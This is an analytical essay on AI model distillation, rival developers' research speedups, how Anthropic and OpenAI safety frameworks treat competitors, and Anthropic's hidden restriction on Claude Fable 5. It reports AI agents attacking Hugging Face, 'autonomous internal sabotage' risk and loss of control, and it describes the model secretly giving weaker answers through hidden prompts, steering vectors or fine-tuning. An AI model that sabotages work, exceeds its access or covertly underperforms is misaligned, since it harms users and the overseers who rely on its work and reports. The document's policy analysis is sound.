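Anthropic gave no data or method with this claim. It didn't say which student it used, how it tested the student, or how much biology text it meant by "little". It also didn't report whether training the same student on an open model's traces would have improved it as much. Without that comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the danger comes from access to Claude.

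The claim is plausible for a large student, which was probably trained on plenty of biology during pretraining but couldn't reason well enough to use it. It's less plausible for a small one, because better reasoning doesn't help much if the model lacks the facts. The student that Guha and colleagues trained more than doubled its average score across twelve tests. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, it scored 10.2%, slightly worse than the original Qwen model's 12.7%. Gudibande and colleagues also saw no improvement in subjects that their data barely covered, though they didn't use reasoning traces.

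If Anthropic is right, sellers can't prevent the transfer by refusing questions about pathogens, because ordinary mathematics and coding traces would be enough.

Anthropic also said that its safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. Gudibande and colleagues found that some do, since their student models produced less toxic text as they learned to imitate ChatGPT's refusals. Both can be true, because a student can imitate refusals that appear in its training data, but a rival that collects solutions to coding problems will see few of them. The rival also can't copy the separate classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen requests.

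### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They said it significantly shortened development and cut the cost of training a frontier model, but they didn't estimate how many months or how much money it saved. They inferred its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much they gained. Because distillation costs so little, a company might well use it heavily even if it were only moderately useful.

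Lambert disputed this view months before the agencies published it. In February, when Anthropic had accused only DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, he estimated that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. He also thought that distillation helps most with skills a developer has no training pipeline for yet, and that it wasn't crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training.

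Anthropic's later totals weaken the part of his argument that depends on volume. By the same method, the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of that could be code that Claude reread at every step, so the useful training text may be far smaller, but the amount is hard to call negligible.

Lambert's technical argument doesn't depend on volume. In large-scale reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a rival can't substitute Claude's. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Fable 5, Lambert says distillation mainly provides early examples of a behaviour, typically around a million prompts with good answers. The developer still has to go through a long process of filtering, further training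 and reinforcement learning. Distillation contributes less as more of a model's final quality comes from reinforcement learning.

He also rejects the idea that Chinese companies used Fable 5 to score their models' attempts during reinforcement learning, because that would cost too much and the scores would be unreliable. Contrary to the agencies' account, he thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3.

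*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese developers much. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could do that too, but they prefer to distil because it's cheaper and easier. They could also start without any such examples, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's.

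R1-Zero is good evidence that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without a rival's reasoning traces. But when DeepSeek first tried the same training method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, it saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The method worked on larger models, so a developer without a large model would depend more on distillation. R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read, and DeepSeek used a few thousand starting examples to fix this in R1.

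Both critics would lose if governments restricted distillation, just as Anthropic would gain. Zyphra distils other companies' models, and Lambert's team used a lot of AI-generated data to train Olmo 3. Both also know from experience how much work remains once a developer has the data, which the advisory barely mentions.

Their argument has a weakness, however. The Zyphra researcher says the real difficulties in reinforcement learning include building varied environments and checking answers reliably, and Anthropic says Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude for parts of this work. If so, access to Claude was helping with the stage that supposedly doesn't depend on it. Cutting a rival off could then slow its reinforcement learning even if its training data contained none of Claude's text. Studies of distillation don't measure what a rival would lose in research help.

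Epoch AI takes a position between the agencies and the critics. It tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. Its evidence includes DeepSeek's student models and Olmo 3. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but Epoch treats this result as an upper bound on the savings from distillation, which was only one part of the method. Epoch also warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere.

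Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation were equivalent to tripling a rival's computing power, it would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to a little over threefold. That would be a large benefit, but the rival would still have to do most of a frontier developer's work with fewer chips. The agencies' word "core" therefore seems too strong, though the Zyphra researcher probably underestimates how much suddenly losing access would harm a developer that had built its methods around it.

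### Why a four-month lag doesn't settle the argument

Epoch estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but this lag doesn't show how much distillation helped their developers, though people sometimes treat it as a measure of that. The lag could be four months because distillation saved them half a year, or because they are good at their work and distillation saved them no time.

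Other causes can shorten a lag. Developers read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, and several built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Sellers may also delay a release, which lets followers catch up with the models on the market. Lambert adds that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. A shortage of chips, however, lengthens the lag.

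The lag's stability is just as hard to interpret. Epoch suspects the lag has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power hasn't changed much, but that gap could also have grown while Chinese developers compensated by getting better at distillation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how a developer's models would have turned out without access. They could compare a company's lag before and after a seller blocked it, as long as its chip supply didn't change at the same time. Zhipu's reported delay to GLM-5.5 is the closest example so far, but it coincided with restrictions on chips.

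We can roughly calculate how short the lag could be if a rival relied on distillation, using the following illustrative figures. Anthropic seems to have held Fable 5 back for at least two months after training it, according to Lambert's rough estimate in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days, so half a month could be enough to collect the data. Epoch uses three months as a round figure for a new training run. One month for fine-tuning and half a month for testing are assumptions.

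| Step | Fine-tuning an existing model | A new training run |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds the finished teacher back | 2 months | 2 months |
| Rival collects the outputs | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Rival trains the student | 1 month | 3 months |
| Rival tests and releases the student | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| **Lag behind the teacher's release** | **2 months** | **4 months** |
| **Lag behind the end of the teacher's training** | **4 months** | **6 months** |

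The shortest lag in this example is therefore two months after the model's public release, or four months after the seller finished it. A rival could save some time by starting to train before it had collected all the outputs, but it couldn't start before the teacher went on sale unless it got outputs some other way. The table also assumes that the student becomes as good as the teacher, which the smaller students in DeepSeek's experiments did not.

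The four months in the second column happen to match Epoch's estimate, but this isn't evidence that distillation causes the lag, because slightly different assumptions would give three or five months. The calculation shows only that four months is enough time for distillation. By then the seller is likely to have a better model in internal use, so a rival that depends on copying will always be behind.

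### What research help does to real output

Research help has no built-in delay of this kind, because a rival can use code written by a hosted model in its next experiment that same day. It is hard to measure how much this speeds up the research. The best data come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company with a "2x mandate" for AI. Pull requests written with AI changed about 56% more lines than others, and the company accepted them at the same rate. But they took 22% longer from start to finish, after adjusting for their size, and received about 9% more comments from human reviewers. The company kept up mainly by reducing human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose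 from about 19% to 84%.

AI sped up writing code, and checking it became the bottleneck. A rival might accept less checking, particularly for experimental code it will soon throw away. But in training software that runs for months on thousands of chips, an unnoticed bug could lose the rival more time than the reduced checking saved.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI use. The true share is probably higher, since programmers can use AI without leaving a trace, and developers keep much of their most important training code private. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The review rate for those with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower,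 but weighting the results by contributor removed the difference.

Neither study measures whether the developers' models improved faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast comes closer to measuring this, but Anthropic could use its unreleased models, so an API customer would probably gain less.

A simple calculation shows why a large speedup in coding can produce a modest speedup in research. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

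$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a project takes twelve weeks, and half that time is spent on programming and analysis that AI can do three times faster. Those six weeks shrink to two and the other six stay the same, so the project takes eight weeks and goes 1.5 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so AI could at most double the project's speed.

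Limited computing power can lower the speedup further. Suppose experiments keep the rival's chips fully occupied for ten of the project's twelve weeks. Unless the rival runs fewer experiments or makes them more efficient, the project will still take at least ten weeks however quickly AI writes the code, so the speedup is at most 1.2. The limit is tighter for a Chinese developer that can't buy enough chips, though help with efficient training code would ease it.

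A rival that lost access also wouldn't have to go back to working by hand, because it could use its own model or an open one. Suppose that model did the same half of the work twice as fast instead of three times as fast. The whole project would then go 1.33 times as fast as it would by hand, compared with 1.5 times with the hosted model. Access to the hosted model would therefore make the rival's research only about 12% faster. The gain would be larger if open models were much worse at research, and close to zero if they were nearly as good.

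How much this reduces the lag also depends on the leader's speed. Suppose a rival is four months behind a leader and both have been advancing at the same pace. If the rival now works 1.5 times faster and the leader doesn't speed up, the rival gains half a month every month and catches up in eight months. If the leader goes twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the rival falls further behind each month by half a month of progress at the old pace, even with access to Claude, compared with about two-thirds of a month with the weaker model.

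The leader also has the advantage that its gains can compound, because each better model helps it build the next. A rival that rents Claude builds a better model of its own, but keeps using Claude for research until its own model is better at it. Until then, its research tools improve only when Anthropic releases something new. Even the leader's acceleration fades unless each round adds enough speed to offset research getting harder. Epoch wrote in April that the leaders' gains from running more and better AI systems were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years.

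Whether research help advances the frontier depends mostly on who receives it. A 12% speedup would probably help MiniMax, which has less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget, catch up a little sooner to a level others had already reached. OpenAI was building GPT-5 in 2025 when Anthropic accused OpenAI staff of using Claude's coding tools. The same speedup could help such a company build the world's next leading model weeks sooner.

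## Whether safety frameworks count a faster competitor as a risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat faster AI research as a possible danger in their safety frameworks, but mainly when it happens inside the company that built the model. Neither has a threshold for how much its models speed up research by a customer that is also an AI developer. Each company mentions competitors mostly to explain when it might relax its own safeguards.

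### Whose research the thresholds measure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for AI research automation. The threshold covers systems that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because faster AI research could make every other danger in the policy develop very quickly.

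Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast, automation plausibly accounts for much of the speedup, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. When Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in April, it explained that "twice as fast" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, and the gain would be 81-fold.

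METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is close to this level. But METR looked only at well-specified tasks, and its baseline was a period ending in October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. The policy requires a baseline in which AI contributed little to progress.

The policy doesn't make clear whether the doubling has to happen at Anthropic or across the industry. If it means the industry, rivals that speed up with Claude's help could in principle contribute to crossing the threshold. They would have to speed up far more than the illustrative rival in the previous section, which gained about 12% from access, while the threshold requires 100%. Anthropic clarified in July that a steady or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. A rival that used Claude to keep up its pace during a chip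 shortage therefore wouldn't count toward the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its effect is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research agent or several months in which a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 (for example, four weeks).

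The High threshold is explicitly about OpenAI's own researchers. If OpenAI sold the same model to a rival, the rival's researchers would presumably get a similar assistant, but OpenAI wouldn't have to estimate how much it sped up their work.

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. It proposes halting development once an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This test would at least measure what the model can do for any user, but the response would still be to halt development, and the test wouldn't show which customers a developer should be careful with.

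### What the thresholds require

| | Anthropic, automated research | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers | OpenAI's High security standard | Not yet specified |
| Internal controls | Logs of all critical AI development, checks on Claude's behaviour | None specified | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
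| Limits on customers' AI research | None specified | None specified | None specified |

OpenAI's framework sets lighter requirements for self-improvement than for its other categories. OpenAI must protect a model against misuse before releasing it if the model reaches the High level in biology or hacking, but High in self-improvement requires only security controls. The framework would therefore let OpenAI sell a model that reaches High in self-improvement to any AI developer without restricting how the developer used it. OpenAI describes this level mainly as an early warning that gives it time to prepare for the Critical level.

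According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, once a model reaches Anthropic's threshold, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap whatever its competitors do. One goal is for Anthropic's testers to become better than outsiders at finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This would make any restriction on customers harder to evade, but Anthropic doesn't say in the policy that AI research should be restricted.

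The policy goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it calls for any developer whose model reaches this threshold to make a strong argument that its products won't make any "user or team of users", even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. A rival developer that uses Claude is a team of users. If it built a model with Claude's help and then caused a catastrophe by losing control of it, Claude would arguably have made that catastrophe more likely. So the recommendation could cover a faster rival if read literally.

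Anthropic probably didn't intend that reading. The safeguards it suggests, resistance to jailbreaks and quick detection of banned uses, are better suited to stopping a customer who wants help with a weapon than an engineer who wants help with training code. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. In 2025 it explained that the dangers behind an earlier version of the threshold generally came from "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems and didn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. A model has far more opportunity to sabotage AI development from inside Anthropic than through an API.

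An early version of the policy committed Anthropic to protecting models against distillation attacks as part of ASL-2, one of its lower security standards. Anthropic dropped the commitment in October 2024, saying that models at that level hadn't reached potentially harmful capabilities, though distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. Version 3.4 mentions distillation only in the changelog entry for that change, although Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of it five months earlier. The limits Anthropic placed on Fable 5's help with frontier model development in June aren't in the policy either. Anthropic can therefore change its approach to distillation or to these limits without revising its main safety commitments.

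In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and described closer monitoring, better alignment and stronger security for its own models, mostly during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, similarly organises safeguards by whether OpenAI's models are in use in research, among its employees or among its customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI mentioned groups trying to distil its models when it described growing attempts at misuse. Treating distillation as misuse doesn't commit OpenAI to assessing how much it speeds up a competitor.

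### Competitors as a reason to relax safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's caution would achieve less. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

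Fortune (2025) summarized this as allowing the release of a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, and reported that experts disagreed about OpenAI's new framework. The summary leaves out the conditions, which are fairly strict as written. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and being "more protective than the other AI developer" is easy if the other developer has hardly any protection.

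Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Under the rewritten policy, it promises to delay development or deployment only in particular circumstances, all involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
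|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until it does |
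| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row applies when none of the others do, and it describes the situation that people worried about a race fear most. Anthropic later clarified that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

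Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because, if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". So it sees less careful rivals as a source of risk. It also treats some rivals as potential thieves, since it recommends protecting model weights against the most capable attackers who aren't subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime. But it draws no conclusion in the policy about whether to sell them access to Claude.

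Selling access to such a rival could weaken Anthropic's obligations. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and its nearest competitor is a year behind. Anthropic must then delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If the competitor uses Claude to speed up its research and narrows the gap to two months, Anthropic may conclude that it no longer has a significant lead, which would end its obligation to delay. The policy doesn't define how large a lead must be to count as significant.

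A similar problem arises with what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that its models add relatively little risk given the other AI systems that exist. If it relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report if the argument played a major role. But Anthropic doesn't have to say whether its sales helped those competitors advance. It could sell Claude to a careless rival, then cite the rival's progress as a reason to go ahead with its next model.

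Anthropic could close this gap in its policy by estimating, in its regular risk reports, how much AI development its known rivals do with Claude. This would be a small addition, since Anthropic already says those reports cover its actions as well as its models, and selling access is an action.

### What Californian and European rules cover

Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) nor the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to be aimed at the risk of speeding up other developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it complies with both. The framework covers hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is a company's summary of its duties, not a legal ruling, but OpenAI would have had good reason to list a faster rival if it thought regulators expected it to.

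Loss of control is the risk that comes closest to covering a faster competitor. If a rival lost control of a model it had built with GPT-6, a regulator might argue that OpenAI should have foreseen it. OpenAI would reply that the rival chose the training method, ran the tests and decided to release the model. The regulator would probably accept this, since the rules would normally hold the rival responsible for its own model.

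### The argument for counting a faster rival

The case for adding a faster rival to a safety framework depends on four claims:

1. Access to the seller's models speeds up the rival's AI research by a material amount.
2. The rival is less careful than the seller, or a closer race makes every developer less careful.
3. The resulting harm could be as severe as the harms the framework already covers.
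4. Refusing access would slow the rival down, because it has no equally good substitute.

If all four are true, selling access increases a risk that the seller says it wants to reduce, and the seller could reduce that risk by refusing access. Refusing would do little to make anyone safer if any of the four is false.

The speedup is the most uncertain of these because the available estimates are small or indirect. A critic can also argue that a rival that only catches up doesn't make the world's most dangerous model more dangerous.

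A developer that catches up with the frontier can increase the risk without moving the frontier, because one more company then has to handle a dangerous model safely. If five developers can build a model that helps with biological weapons, rather than one, five sets of safeguards have to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the choices of the people building AI matter enormously when many of them can build powerful systems. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in people believing that it matters who builds AI, but the reasoning holds whichever developer is the careful one.

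### Whether the rival would be less careful

A company that sells API access is a poor judge of whether its competitors are careful, because it has a commercial reason to think badly of them. Its own record may also be no better. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then had to pause some of its training and tighten its research systems. A rival that ran its experiments more securely might have made the world safer by getting ahead of OpenAI.

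Sellers could partly avoid this problem by using a standard that someone else applies. Anthropic's policy already includes a similar idea, that developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. A seller could extend this to model access, and consider a rival less of a risk if independent auditors had checked the rival's safeguards. No such regime exists yet, so for now sellers would still have to judge rivals themselves.

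The other half of the claim, that a closer race makes everyone less careful, doesn't require anyone to identify a careless rival. Amodei (2026) also holds this view, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic wouldn't pause on its own, because that would give the "least cautious" developers a chance to catch up. The clauses that let the two companies relax their safeguards are further evidence, since the companies wrote them expecting competition to affect how careful they could be.

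A developer in a close race can still slow down, as OpenAI did in 2026. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors carried on, and it acknowledged that this hurt its competitive position. But OpenAI did this after a serious and embarrassing incident, and it might have been less willing without one.

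A simple calculation shows how the two halves of the claim differ. Let $q$ be the chance that a rival is the first to build a dangerously capable system, $r$ the chance of a catastrophe if it is, and $c$ the chance of a catastrophe if the leader gets there first. The overall risk is

$$R = (1-q)\,c + q\,r$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's chance of being first ($q$) is 10%, the risk if the rival is first ($r$) is 20%, and the risk if the leader is first ($c$) is 10%. The overall risk is then 11%. If access raises $q$ to 12%, the overall risk rises to 11.2%. If the leader also sees the rival getting closer and cuts its testing, raising $c$ to 11%, the overall risk rises to about 12.1%. In this example, most of the added risk comes from the leader's reaction.

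If the rival is as careful as the leader, $r$ equals $c$ and it makes no difference which developer arrives first. If the rival is more careful, helping it reduces the risk, unless the leader's reaction cancels the benefit. The formula also leaves out any harm from the developer that arrives second, so it probably understates the risk from having more developers.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) questions an assumption behind this argument. He complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If he is right to doubt that, $c$ may be nearly as high as $r$, and a seller would achieve more by slowing its own research than by slowing its customers'. Anthropic also speeds up its own research much more than it is likely to speed up any rival's, which is a good reason for a seller to count internal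 research first, but not to ignore what its customers gain.

### Whether the harm is severe enough

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A faster competitor would injure people only if it built a dangerous model sooner, failed to make it safe, and either released it or lost control of it.

But the same is true of a developer's own faster research, which OpenAI already tracks. It made self-improvement its own category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Such an acceleration could be as dangerous at another developer with similar models and enough chips. In the example above, access added 0.2 percentage points to the risk before counting any reaction from the leader. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that is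 2,000 expected deaths.

An average death toll doesn't establish a plausible path to thousands of deaths. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk from a faster rival meets the measurability criterion least well, because OpenAI can test its own model and survey its own staff but can't see how many chips a customer has, how many of the customer's engineers use GPT-6 or how much of their code ends up in a training run. The harm may also be remediable, since the rival could still improve its safeguards and a government could step in before anything went wrong.

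OpenAI's framework lists "research categories" for risks that don't meet all five criteria but need more work. These currently include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI could start by adding the risk of speeding up other developers to these categories, which would commit it to studying how to measure that risk without restricting anyone yet.

### Whether refusing access would slow the rival

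A rival that Anthropic turned away could switch to another model. In the previous section's example, refusing access removed only about a third of the rival's 50% speedup, because a weaker substitute preserved the rest.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a rough upper limit on how much API access helps Chinese developers. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely, so following reduces their lag by about seven months. But that reduction also comes from published techniques, efficiency gains that American companies have already shown to work, buying the same training environments, and theft. Refusing to sell them access would remove only part of this benefit, and many of them already get around bans.

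When developers set the thresholds in their safety frameworks, they don't normally discount a model's risks because a competitor offers a similar model. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for novel weapons. Neither company compares its model with a competitor's latest one, because then each could say it added nothing to what the other already offered, and nobody would need safeguards. By the same standard, a seller should compare a rival that uses Claude with one that has only old tools, which puts the speedup in the example closer to 50% than to 12%.

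An old baseline is useful for deciding whether a capability is dangerous, but it doesn't make refusing a customer effective. If a rival can quickly switch to an equally good model, turning it away loses the seller money without slowing the rival. The case for refusal is therefore much stronger if all the leading sellers refuse the same customer, or if one seller's model is clearly better at AI research than the rest. Sellers that agreed to shut out a competitor would risk breaking competition law, so a joint refusal would probably need government backing.

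### The danger of one developer getting far ahead

Refusing access to every rival could also leave one developer with a very large lead. That would be dangerous if the leader's models were misaligned, because fewer people elsewhere would have comparable systems to notice the problem or defend against it. Such a lead would also concentrate power. Anthropic's definition of its threshold includes rapid disruption of the global balance of power, which one company could cause by itself.

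People Matters reports that in a November post for OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they want many companies to succeed, partly because competition prevents power from concentrating in one organisation. They also want common safety standards, so that careful developers aren't at a disadvantage. OpenAI would benefit from this arrangement because it would be one of the companies that succeed.

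A lead gives a careful developer time. Anthropic promises to use a significant lead to make its most capable models safe, and Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects that are not slowing down. Anthropic's promise is hard to rely on because the company decides for itself whether it is ahead. It also requires "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, so it could be well ahead and still not be sure enough to slow down.

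Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington, they had no clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that a larger lead was always better. If companies think the same way, refusing access to rivals could widen the lead without ever making the leader more careful.

This objection is much stronger against refusing every competitor than against refusing a few. A seller could continue to sell to most rivals and restrict AI research only by those that won't let outsiders check their safeguards. OpenAI's framework already allows something similar for other risks, since a developer can show that a dangerous model is safe to release by showing that the people who get access can be trusted with it. Careful rivals could then keep up with the leader and limit its power, and careless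 ones would have a reason to improve.

### Why missing safeguards are a different problem

Anthropic's claim that distilled models lack Claude's safeguards is about misuse, not a competitor's faster research. The concern is that a distilled model won't refuse when someone asks it for help with an attack. In February 2026 Anthropic warned that this danger would multiply if Chinese developers published the weights of such models.

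In the same post, Anthropic said that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in "a fraction of the time" it would take to develop them independently. Distillation could save that time even if the student model refused every dangerous request. Anthropic used this claim mainly to argue that distillation undermines export controls on chips, which are meant to preserve America's lead.

| | Missing safeguards | Faster research |
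|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A user gets dangerous help from the rival's model | The rival reaches dangerous capabilities before it, or anyone else, is ready |
| Does it apply to distillation? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it apply to research help? | Hardly, since the rival's model needn't learn from the seller's outputs | Yes |
| Could the rival fix it by adding good safeguards? | Largely | Only in part, since the race would still be closer |
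| Could a small or outdated model cause it? | Yes, if it knows enough to help with an attack | Probably not |

A company that distils Claude and then trains its model to refuse dangerous requests has dealt with most of the misuse problem, but it still gets a better model sooner than it otherwise would. An engineer who uses Claude to repair a training script isn't copying Claude's answers into another model, so there are no safeguards to lose. If sellers worry only about missing safeguards, they have no reason to restrict that engineer.

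Safety frameworks can cover a distilled model's missing safeguards more easily than a competitor's faster research, because they already have thresholds for weapons and hacking. A seller could assess whether someone could distil a dangerous skill out of its model, just as it assesses whether someone could steal the weights. Faster research would need a new kind of assessment, in which the seller examines what a customer is building and how carefully that customer works, as well as what its own model can do.

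## Withholding help with AI research from customers: the case of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried restricting help with AI research by subject, regardless of who asked, which was simpler than assessing its customers. When it put Claude Fable 5 on sale on 9 June, it set the model to give weaker answers to people who wanted help developing frontier models, without telling them. Researchers protested, and by the end of the next day Anthropic had promised to make the restriction visible. It kept the restriction and has since added a similar one to another model.

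### What Anthropic restricted and why

Anthropic never defined frontier model development precisely. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives three examples: pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training on many machines, and AI chip design. The card doesn't state what model size or amount of computing power triggers the restriction.

The first reason Anthropic gave was that it worried about accelerating AI development in general, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had raised the same concern in a February risk report, and said it was still uncertain how severe the danger was. In the original wording, which Lambert quotes in Interconnects, Anthropic also pointed to recent models' ability to speed up their own development.

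Anthropic's second reason was enforcement. Its terms already ban customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected traffic and their total traffic was average for a customer, the restriction would affect 30% of it. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect 3%.

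A small total also doesn't show that the restriction affects the right people. Suppose 100 of every million requests concern frontier model development. If Anthropic's system caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 210 others, it would flag 300 requests, or 0.03%. It would wrongly flag about one innocent request in 4,800, yet 70% of the requests it flagged would be innocent. The concentration in a few organisations is reassuring, because random mistakes would be spread over many customers, but a university group that trains small models every day could trigger the system repeatedly. Anthropic left the estimate out when it revised this part of the card.

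### How the hidden version worked

Fable 5 also had restrictions on hacking, biology and distillation. These relied on classifiers, separate AI systems that check each conversation for restricted subjects. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. If a request concerned frontier model development, Fable 5 would answer it itself, but less well and with no notice.

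Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken the answers. The simplest is to modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see. Another is a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations as it runs. If $h$ is the normal output of one of the model's layers, the developer replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with some kind of behaviour and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push the model that way. The weights stay the same.

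The last example was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one common form, the developer replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but $A$ and $B$ together might have only 65,536. The developer can apply this addition to flagged requests and leave it off for all others.

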